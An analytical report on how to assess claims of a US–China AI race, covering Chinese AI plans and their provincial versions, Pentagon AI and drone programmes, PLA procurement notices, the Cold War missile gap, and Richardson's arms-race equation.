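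Sheehan had collected examples of the fourth step years earlier in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). Police in a district of Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved in. Tianjin's $15 billion fund was part of the same wave of local projects. The central government hadn't drawn up these projects, and Sheehan expected many like them to be wasteful.

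Central officials planned China's high-speed rail network and state-owned companies built most of it, at a cost of around $360 billion. Sheehan calls the 2017 AI plan, by contrast, a "wish list". In English translation, it has about 530 words of strategic goals and 6,704 words of tasks, including smart fisheries and parcel sorting. Some AI work is more like the railways, notably Chinese chip development and military projects.

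The second step is the hardest to check, because the party doesn't publish its criteria for evaluating officials. Results are also hard to attribute to the plan. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, according to *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). The national plan came out in July 2017, when more than half the year had passed, so the fifth step may not explain the whole jump. Sheehan, who talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time, believes the plan had a real effect but accepts that nobody can fully separate it from existing momentum.

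The six questions work much better on China's AI regulations. In 2023, for instance, the internet regulator in effect blocked the wide release of large language models for eight months, then made companies wait months more for what amounted to a licence. Companies didn't need to guess at anyone's career incentives to know they couldn't launch their chatbots.

### The 2017 plan and its provincial versions

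The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with language close to a race frame. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", in which China should build a "first-mover advantage". The plan calls for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also sets targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

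The first responses to the national plan came within months. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a three-year action plan. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* points out that its targets were more concrete. By the end of 2018 more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies, by Nesta's count. Not every local policy was a response to the national plan, because some cities, including Hangzhou and Hefei, had started before it.

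Nesta also added up the local targets for 2020 and got a core AI industry worth 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, reached almost the same total and published a fuller breakdown, here in billions of yuan:

| | National target | Sum of provincial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry, 2020 | 150 | 432 |
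| Core AI industry, 2025 | 400 | 704 |
| Related industries, 2020 | 1,000 | 1,958 |
| Related industries, 2025 | 5,000 | 4,670 |

The 432 billion total is uncertain. It covers 13 provinces, including province-level cities such as Beijing. Beijing and three others had set targets for other years, so Khanal and colleagues estimated their 2020 figures from growth rates. Shanghai's 100 billion is for the "important" AI industry, which may be a different category. Without those five, the total falls to 142 billion. But the other eight provinces, which don't include the country's two leading AI cities, had together still planned for almost the whole national target.

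Provinces evidently wanted to look ambitious, which fits Sheehan's account, but the totals are poor evidence of anything else. They are targets for industry output, not promises of government spending. Nesta also warns that the line between core AI and related industries is fuzzy, so an official who wanted a big number could use a broad definition.

The provinces also gave different reasons for their plans than Beijing did. Khanal and colleagues found 14 references to international competition or national competitiveness in the national plan and eight to national security. All the provincial plans together had 11 and four. Anhui cited competition as a reason for its plan, but it meant competition with other Chinese provinces. So a local AI project can follow from a national plan that cites international rivalry even if the officials in charge mainly want local growth. Local spending is therefore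 weak evidence that China is reacting to the United States, even where it is good evidence that Chinese governments are acting.

A quick response also doesn't always indicate a serious one. Provinces with stronger companies and universities generally took longer to produce a plan. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the faster provinces more or less copied the national document to show loyalty, without working out how to implement it.

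### AI Plus and its 90 percent target

The AI Plus plan of 2025 has six priority areas: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. Its most quoted numbers are its adoption targets for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", which are over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030.

It isn't clear what the percentages are percentages of. Singer reads them as concrete targets for large parts of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the percentages covered the six areas or the whole economy. Their answers varied, but most said the text doesn't settle it. Sheehan concludes that the targets are more of a gesture, since nobody could measure them even if the wording were clearer. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German research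 institute MERICS, Arcesati likewise reads them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

If they are signals, later documents should contain firmer numbers, and some do. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued in January with seven other government bodies, sets 2027 targets that include 1,000 AI agents for industry, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses of AI in factories. Officials can count these, although someone will have to decide which agents qualify as "high-level". The ministries also encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for computing time, but the local governments must find the money themselves.

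Sheehan doubts that AI Plus will work, mainly because local governments are short of money. They used to earn huge sums by selling land to developers, but the property slump has cut that income. Their revenue fell from about 25 percent of China's economic output in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Some have stopped paying employees and contractors on time, or have squeezed local businesses for fines and alleged back taxes. Officials in that position may want to respond to AI Plus but be unable to afford it.

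Private investors had also pulled back. On the figures Sheehan uses, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government after its crackdown on technology companies. AI is also harder to install than the services that spread under Internet Plus, a similar campaign that began in 2015. A restaurant could easily start taking mobile payments, but a factory may have to reorganise its work around an AI system. Singer makes a similar argument and adds that a hospital might need years of development before AI fits its procedures.

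Sheehan also sets out the case for success:

- The cash shortage is uneven. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong are in better shape than most places, and they are where new uses of AI would probably start anyway.
- Investors may be ready to return now that the government has clearly embraced AI.
- China has a vast manufacturing base and makes robots close to the factories that would use them.
- A plan gives officials political cover to experiment, which can cost very little. Judges may also take it as a hint to let AI companies train on copyrighted material.

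On balance, Sheehan expects AI Plus to disappoint. AI may still spread quickly through China's economy, but Sheehan thinks the cause would be an economic recovery, cheaper technology or determined entrepreneurs rather than the plan.

The argument about private money has since weakened. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from March, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reports that large Chinese banks were sharply increasing their lending to technology firms. Several AI and chip companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax, had also gone public, which gives early investors a way to get their money back. The new loans and share sales don't help county governments that can't pay their contractors.

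### A clause about general AI

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Commentators have disagreed about its tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other technologies. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

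A five-year plan also includes some targets that resemble orders. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, lists 20 main indicators and labels each one "binding" or "anticipatory". The government will assign responsibility for meeting the binding indicators, but it undertakes only to create favourable conditions for the others. Eight indicators are binding, on subjects such as schooling, air quality and grain. None of the 20 indicators measures AI. The closest is an anticipatory one, the share of core digital industries in the economy, which is to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

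The most disputed words are in chapter 12, at the end of a sentence that encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. EUCLERA translates them as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces the Chinese wording, which contains no word for "actively".

The Chinese phrase translated as "general AI" is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Triolo translates it as "artificial general intelligence", and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose" AI, meaning AI with many uses. American definitions of AGI usually also require human-like intelligence.

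Usage supports both translations. Chinese officials apply *tongyong* to large language models that aren't built for a particular industry, where it clearly means "general-purpose", and the next sentence of the Five-Year Plan is about such models. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, has the whole phrase in its name. The phrase also appeared in the 2017 plan, in a passage about mathematical models and theory, so anyone who thinks Beijing first mentioned AGI in 2026 has to explain why the 2017 use doesn't count.

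Whichever translation is right, the clause doesn't assign anyone a task, set a date or provide a budget. Costigan also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, didn't mention AGI. This suggests that the government's interest in AGI is long-term.

### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

A government can be interested in AGI without racing to build it. Showing that China is racing would require evidence that Beijing is putting large resources into building AGI first.

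The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* comes closest to arguing that AGI is central to China's national AI strategy. Some of the evidence comes from national documents and speeches, and the rest is local. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told the party's Politburo to seize the advantage in the field. Locally, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI in 2020. The city adopted measures in 2023 that included exploring new paths to general AI, and Anhui and Shanghai followed with their own programmes.

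The speeches are weak evidence that China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown's analysis concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. The AI Plus plan doesn't use it either, but the analysis counts the plan's targets for smart devices and agents as "applied AGI". That definition is so broad that it would include a government plan to give everyone a better phone. The local programmes are more persuasive because they involve real institutions and subsidies, but here too the meaning of "general AI" is unclear in translation. Anhui's "general AI" competition, which attracted more than 300 project teams, was about innovative applications. That sounds more like finding uses for general-purpose models than building a human-level mind. The Beijing institute is the clearest case of an effort to build such a mind.

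Analysts on the other side emphasise where the government and companies put their effort. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies mostly compete to make AI cheaper to run, get more people to use it and build it into physical products, though it names as exceptions the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who talk about AGI. Sheehan points out that AI Plus will be the party's biggest effort in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips and talent, and that they will go towards applications. Arcesati expects the other main theme to be self-reliance, especially in chips. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also sees wide adoption as the focus of the Five-Year Plan.

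Some of this evidence would look the same either way. A Chinese laboratory that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough advanced chips would work on efficiency too. Jamestown's analysis also makes a fair point that adoption and frontier research can support each other, so a big adoption programme doesn't rule out a big AGI programme. More useful evidence would come from choices where the two aims conflict:

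| Choice | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If adoption and self-reliance come first |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce advanced chips | A few laboratories get most of them | Many industries share them |
| Foreign chips | China buys all it can | China limits imports to help its own chipmakers |
| Very large computing clusters | The state builds them quickly for frontier models | The state goes slowly, or rents them to many users |
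| General AI in official plans | An agency gets a budget and a deadline | Researchers may "explore" it |

Public evidence from the spring of 2026 favours the right-hand column on three of the four rows. Brookings reports that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, after Washington had agreed to allow its sale to China. The Five-Year Plan provides for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, and its clause on general AI has no budget or deadline. The distribution of chips among laboratories is harder to observe from outside.

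The import limits are the best of these clues because they slow down China's own AI developers. They are evidence against a sprint, but much weaker evidence against a patient effort by a government that expects AGI to take many years and wants its own chip industry first. There could also be a secret programme. Sheehan thinks it reasonable to ask whether the talk of applications is a smokescreen and says this can't be ruled out. But a plan that doesn't mention AGI isn't evidence of such a programme, so people who believe in one need evidence from elsewhere.

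### What to look for after a plan appears

As of December 2026, AI Plus is 15 months old, and its first targets are for 2027. Sheehan expects such plans to have most of their effect within about two years. It is therefore too early to judge the results, but observers can already look for responses to the plan.

Ministry measures are the easiest to find. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) came out within weeks of AI Plus and went to provincial agencies and state-owned companies. The manufacturing measures followed four months later. MIIT cites AI Plus by name as the policy it is carrying out, so the connection is easy to check. Khanal and colleagues used similar citations to trace the 2017 plan through provincial documents. But citations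 are easy to add, and officials can attach a fashionable plan to work they were already doing.

Procurement notices are better evidence, since they can show who bought what and for how much. Procurement rules matter too. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 percent cheaper when officials compare bids. A Chinese product could then cost 25 percent more than a foreign one and still be judged equal on price. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity. Companies have responded to the government's signals. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. These policies and responses mostly serve self-reliance.

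Provincial budgets would help to test Sheehan's doubts about money. Researchers could compare a province's spending on AI before and after its own AI Plus plan, listing separately any money it has only announced. If rich provinces increase their spending and poor ones just publish plans, both the optimists and the pessimists will have been partly right.

The criteria for assessing officials would be the most revealing evidence, but they are mostly hidden. The Five-Year Plan includes a promise to refine how the party assesses officials, but no details. Provinces' yearly targets are a partial substitute because officials are likely to work hardest on the numbers their superiors will check.

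Data centres show how strong that incentive can be. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them to meet regional and national targets, often without regard for local demand or power grid capacity. The Five-Year Plan now provides for "orderly" construction, which Schaefer reads as the central government's attempt to regain control over where data centres are built.

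## Finding evidence of military deployment

An army can announce an AI system, sign a contract for it and show it to journalists years before any soldier can use it. Deployment, strictly speaking, means that a unit has received the system and has the training and authority to use it. Most public evidence concerns earlier steps, which headlines often describe as deployment.

| Stage | What it proves | What it leaves open |
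|---|---|---|
| Contract award | The military has committed money to a supplier | Whether the supplier will deliver, and when |
| Test | Something exists and someone has tried it | Whether it works outside the test, and whether anyone will buy it in quantity |
| Delivery | A unit has the equipment or software | Whether anyone there can use it |
| Trained unit | Soldiers have the skills, the doctrine (an agreed way of fighting with the system) and permission to use it | How it performs against an enemy |
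| Use in operations | Commanders have relied on it in earnest | How well it worked, and how much the AI contributed |

A contract can be signed years before a system is deployed. Army Times (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office examined 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes and found that they take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Software and small drones can arrive much faster, and armies at war often use a system before writing doctrine for it.

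The US Army showed in September 2026 that units can receive equipment before they are trained to use it. Hegseth's department had told the Army to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of that month. According to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, the Army had fielded 10,000 and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. But the officer in charge, Colonel Gregory Merkl, said the Army still had to qualify pilots at squad level. It could operate drones only at platoon level, and a platoon contains several squads.

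Those drones are also stronger evidence that the military is deploying drones than that it is deploying AI. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the programme buying them aims to deploy more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027. But if every squad needs a qualified pilot, people are probably still doing much of the flying.

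Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone and satellite images, has been deployed. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that such software had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore's account is strong evidence of use, though we can't tell from it how many of the targets analysts would have found anyway.

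### The memorandum of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the whole Department of War. The strategy uses the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race", without naming a country the department is racing against (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth also tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

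Because this strategy is also a departmental memorandum, many of its provisions are orders with deadlines:

| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Military departments, commands and agencies | Pick at least three AI projects of their own to speed up |
| 30 days | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Appoint someone to lead the integration of AI |
| 60 days | Every component | Submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff |
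| 90 days | The department's AI office | Set benchmarks for the objectivity of AI models |
| 180 days | The head of acquisition | Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services |
| Six months | Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" | Give a first demonstration by their intended users |

The seven projects are the core of the strategy. Hegseth requires each to have a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation, and to show its progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the technology chief. A new board, which also meets monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.

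Outsiders can check little of this. The monthly reports are internal. Hegseth doesn't name the project leaders, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the projects, doesn't name them on its website either. The site lists the office's head, Cameron Stanley, a deputy who oversees all seven projects, and three officials in charge of warfighting, intelligence and office work. It does name the directors of two older programmes, including Maven, so the omission doesn't reflect a general rule against naming people.

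The AI office has to arrange for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, an order that looked hard to meet from the start. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, points out that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. The monthly board can clear individual obstacles, but Courtney argues that it does so only after they arise, and that the department needs a permanent way for one service to accept another's approval.

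### What the seven projects had delivered

By December 2026 the public record looked like this:

| Project | Purpose | Public evidence | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff | 1.7 million people have used it | Delivery, with wide everyday use |
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI, including drone swarms | A four-drone test in January; 25 companies chosen for a second event in June | Test |
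| Agent Network | AI agents that help commanders manage a battle | A launch in June with three partner commands | Suppliers at work |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation | Description only | None |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours" | Description only | None |
| Project Grant | A more active form of deterrence | Description only | None |
| Enterprise Agents | A guide to building AI agents for office work | Description only | None |

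GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, is the clear success. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when Trump returned to office. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that 1.7 million people had since tried the platform and that roughly half a million of them used it nearly every day. The platform offered Google's Gemini at first, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August.

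But Hegseth wanted these models at all classification levels, and in September Mazol still described putting them on the secret and top secret networks as a plan. GenAI.mil mostly helps with office tasks, so it's weak evidence about weapons. It opened in December 2025, a month before the memorandum, so the memorandum could have contributed only to its growth.

The usage figures also need careful reading. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's claim of that weekly figure. The claim contradicts a total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform, unless the two officials were counting different things. Either figure would mean very wide use, but an auditor would want to check it against the logs.

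Swarm Forge has produced small but real tests. In January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first swarm attack of its kind on American soil, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the AI office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the second event, in late June. The office promised to put those companies under contract, so much of the buying comes after the test.

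The Pentagon launched Agent Network on June 25, two weeks before the deadline for a demonstration. In MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, Stanley calls it "warfighting AI at operational scale". But Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that testing and operational evaluation are still to come, so Stanley's phrase described an ambition in June. The project may advance quickly because it builds on Maven's software, which soldiers already use.

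The other four projects may have met the July deadline without the public knowing. Two of them concern intelligence, and Hegseth's memorandum has classified annexes. On the public evidence, one of the seven projects had reached its users.

Independent checks have added little evidence so far. On June 29 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a review of whether the department had acted on recommendations from five earlier reports. The notice contains no findings, and two of the five reports are secret, including one from February on Maven. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what officials tell conferences and reporters. In November the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* says that the change didn't affect the office's programmes,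 and quotes Stanley's claim that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites experts who say the office should publish more about its work, as it used to.

### Replicator: thousands promised, hundreds fielded

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative is a good example of a military promise that can be checked, because it had a target quantity and a deadline. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the department would field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. They were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

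The Pentagon's Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of systems. Only hundreds were in the field by its target date, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator delivered less than half of its minimum target. This rests on one official's account, since the Pentagon has published no total.

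The programme had funding and contracts. The Pentagon sought to move $300 million to it from other programmes in 2023 and received another $200 million for it the next year. The Pentagon also named several of the drones it had chosen and hired seven companies to write software that would let different machines work together.

Much of the trouble came after the contracts were awarded. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says that some of the chosen systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts. In exercises the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the machines, and one uncrewed boat went out of control when its rudder malfunctioned. The Switchblade 600, a flying munition the programme bought widely, cost about $100,000 apiece and struggled against electronic jamming. Palmer Luckey, whose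 company Anduril supplied some of the drones, thought the results weren't that bad overall.

Replicator's contracts in 2024 showed that the American government was acting, but it would have been wrong to report, based on them, that thousands of autonomous weapons were facing China.

The best assessment of the programme is the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), which examined whether the chosen systems met the needs of American commanders in the Pacific. The report is classified, and the inspector general has released no redacted version. Members of Congress have also complained of trouble getting information.

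### What the Warfare Group has fielded

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, but the public record does not show how much the group has delivered.

The nearest thing to a count came on November 4, 2026, when the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year, at a cost of about $782 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* gives the breakdown:

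| Type of system | Number delivered |
|---|---|
| Defences against drones | More than 24,000 |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 |
| Uncrewed boats and submarines | More than 100 |

ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) explains that about 94 percent of the total is equipment for stopping drones, which came through a separate task force. The Warfare Group could have been responsible for some or all of the remaining 1,400 or so. The Pentagon credits the whole delivery to a larger organisation, created in July by combining the group with two other offices.

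The deliveries are still substantial. A force of 1,300 attack drones in one region is more than Replicator's "hundreds", if the former official was right about those. But the announcement doesn't state how many of the drones can find a target or change course without a person.

The group will become harder to track. A new task force under Special Operations Command absorbed it in October, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The task force is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) calls the command a concept for now and says it may need Congress to grant the budget and buying powers Hegseth has in mind. An auditor who finds a delivery under one of these names should check that it hasn't already appeared under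 another.

### Chinese procurement notices

Units of the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many notices to request bids and announce winners. Researchers at CSET have based several studies on these notices.

In 2026 Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul published an analysis of thousands of requests for proposals that PLA units issued in 2023 and 2024. The units wanted AI for uses including combining data from many sensors, helping commanders make decisions and controlling uncrewed vehicles. The requests are excellent evidence of what officers want, and the researchers aptly called their report a wish list. But a request comes before even the first stage of deployment.

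Award notices show which organisations won contracts. In a 2025 study, McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 AI-related notices from the same two years. They found 1,560 winning organisations and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won most often, but nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies or other bodies outside the traditional defence industry that reported no state ownership. Many were young firms.

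Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, while only one mentioned a rival model from Alibaba. The PLA had also sought robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied them.

The fullest breakdown by type is in a 2021 CSET study. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 200. Uncrewed vehicles were the largest group. Others covered surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, training simulations, command and control, and target recognition. The researchers estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly what they thought the Pentagon spent.

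The eightfold difference between the 343 contracts in the first study and the 2,857 in the second doesn't measure growth. The first study covered only part of one year and the second covered two whole years, and the researchers searched different collections in different ways.

Public notices also leave out the most sensitive purchases, and nobody knows how many of these there are. The notices therefore probably overstate the PLA's interest in maintenance software and understate its interest in secret weapons. They do show that Chinese units are buying AI from a wide range of suppliers. But to show deployment, a researcher would need to find the same system later in a named unit's training, preferably more than once and under realistic conditions.

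### Parades, exhibitions and wreckage

China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade can prove that objects of that shape exist, but not that they work, that the army has more than a handful, or that they contain any AI. Organisers also choose what to show, and may well want to impress foreign governments.

In 1965 the Soviet Union paraded a missile called the GR-1 through Red Square and presented it as a weapon that could strike from orbit. The GR-1 never entered service, and its designers never launched a complete one.

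Exhibitions have the same problem, and the exhibitor usually has something to sell. China showed the Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, but it didn't fly until December 2025. Visitors could have mistaken it for a weapon in service when the evidence put it at least two stages short of that.

Russia provides a useful contrast because its opponents can recover its weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a small computer built around an American Nvidia processor. Ukraine has its own reasons to publicise foreign parts in Russian weapons, but other experts can examine recovered hardware. The hardware shows that Russia had fielded a drone with enough computing power for such a task. Wreckage is much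 less useful for learning how often the drone chose its own targets and how often it chose correctly.

Even use in war, the fifth stage on the list, doesn't prove that a machine is ready for it. Russia sent the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, to Syria and promoted it afterwards. At a conference in 2018, Russian specialists revealed that operators had repeatedly lost contact with it and could control it reliably only within a few hundred metres, instead of several kilometres.

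### Secrecy and the missile gap

The US Air Force had a working squadron of F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983 but didn't admit they existed until 1988. If aircraft with their own base and pilots can stay secret for five years, so can a targeting program on a classified network.

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger, because officials guess at what they don't know. The best-known example began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the first ten or so Soviet missiles would be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after that and 500 within two or three years. Politicians and journalists began to talk of a "missile gap". The columnist Joseph Alsop told readers in 1958 to expect 1,000 Soviet missiles by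 1961, and John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| American estimate, December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| Alsop, 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| American estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence of the number in 1961 | About 4 |

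America was in fact ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. The early estimates were of how many missiles Soviet factories could build if the leadership gave them the highest priority, but people repeated them as forecasts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reinforced the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and American officials who believed the Soviets were ahead could quote him in support.

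Satellite photographs settled whether the Soviet Union had a large hidden missile force. American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the country, so people who believed in such a force could suppose that the missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, and that one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The first Soviet missiles were enormous and needed railway lines and large concrete launch sites. By September 1961 analysts had examined enough of the likely places to rule out a large hidden force. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, supported this conclusion.

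Photographs could reveal missile deployments because a country couldn't field many missiles without something large enough for a camera to find. Military AI rarely requires anything so visible. An army can copy a program onto a thousand drones overnight without changing their appearance, or remove it just as easily, so two drones that look identical may differ completely in what they can do without a pilot. The same data centre can train a weapon's software in the morning and run a shopping site in the afternoon.

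Analysts can still count some of what surrounds the software, such as drones, data centres, advanced chips and units that train with uncrewed systems. These counts can set an upper limit, since an army with 1,000 drones can't deploy 5,000 autonomous ones. But analysts can't tell from the counts how many of the 1,000 are autonomous, which leaves room for the same kind of guesswork that produced the figure of 500 missiles.

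## Testing whether an action responds to a rival

A government that signs contracts, fields drones or restricts exports has certainly acted, but in an arms race the rival's build-up must be part of the reason. Outsiders can't observe reasons directly, so they have to infer them from a measure's wording, its timing and what happened afterwards. Five tests help:

1. Target. Does the measure single out the rival, by name or in effect? A tax credit for every data centre in the country doesn't.
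2. Sequence. Did the measure follow something the rival did, and do officials cite that step? Timing alone proves little, since every measure follows something.
3. Trend. Does it go beyond what the government was already doing? If a budget has grown by 8 percent a year for a decade, nobody needs a rival to explain another 8 percent.
4. Other motives. Would lobbying, trade bargaining or a new technology explain the measure equally well?
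5. Answer. Did the rival respond with a measure of its own?

### Richardson's equation

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and a Quaker, began to develop a mathematical theory of arms races. His equation for one country's build-up is

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

- x is the country's level of arms, for which military spending is the usual measure, and dx/dt is how fast that level is changing.
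- y is the rival's level of arms.
- a is the strength of the reaction, meaning how much the country adds each year for every unit the rival has.
- m is the burden. The more a country already spends, the harder it is to spend more, so the term mx slows the build-up.
- g is everything that pushes spending up or down whatever the rival has. Richardson had old grievances and ambitions in mind, but domestic lobbying belongs here too.

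The rival's spending follows an equation of the same form, dy/dt = bx − ny + h. When g and h are positive, spending on both sides grows without limit if ab is greater than mn, because the reactions outweigh the burdens. If ab is smaller than mn, spending levels off.

Someone who says that two countries are in an arms race is saying that a and b are both above zero. Rising budgets can't show this. Suppose that two invented countries, North and South, ignore each other completely, so a = b = 0. Both have a burden of 0.1 a year, and the constant push is 12 in North and 8 in South. In the first year North adds 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 10. Repeating the calculation year by year gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

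| Year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 34.1 |

Both budgets more than double in four years. Plotted against each other, they form a straight line, a correlation of 1, even though neither government has reacted to the other.

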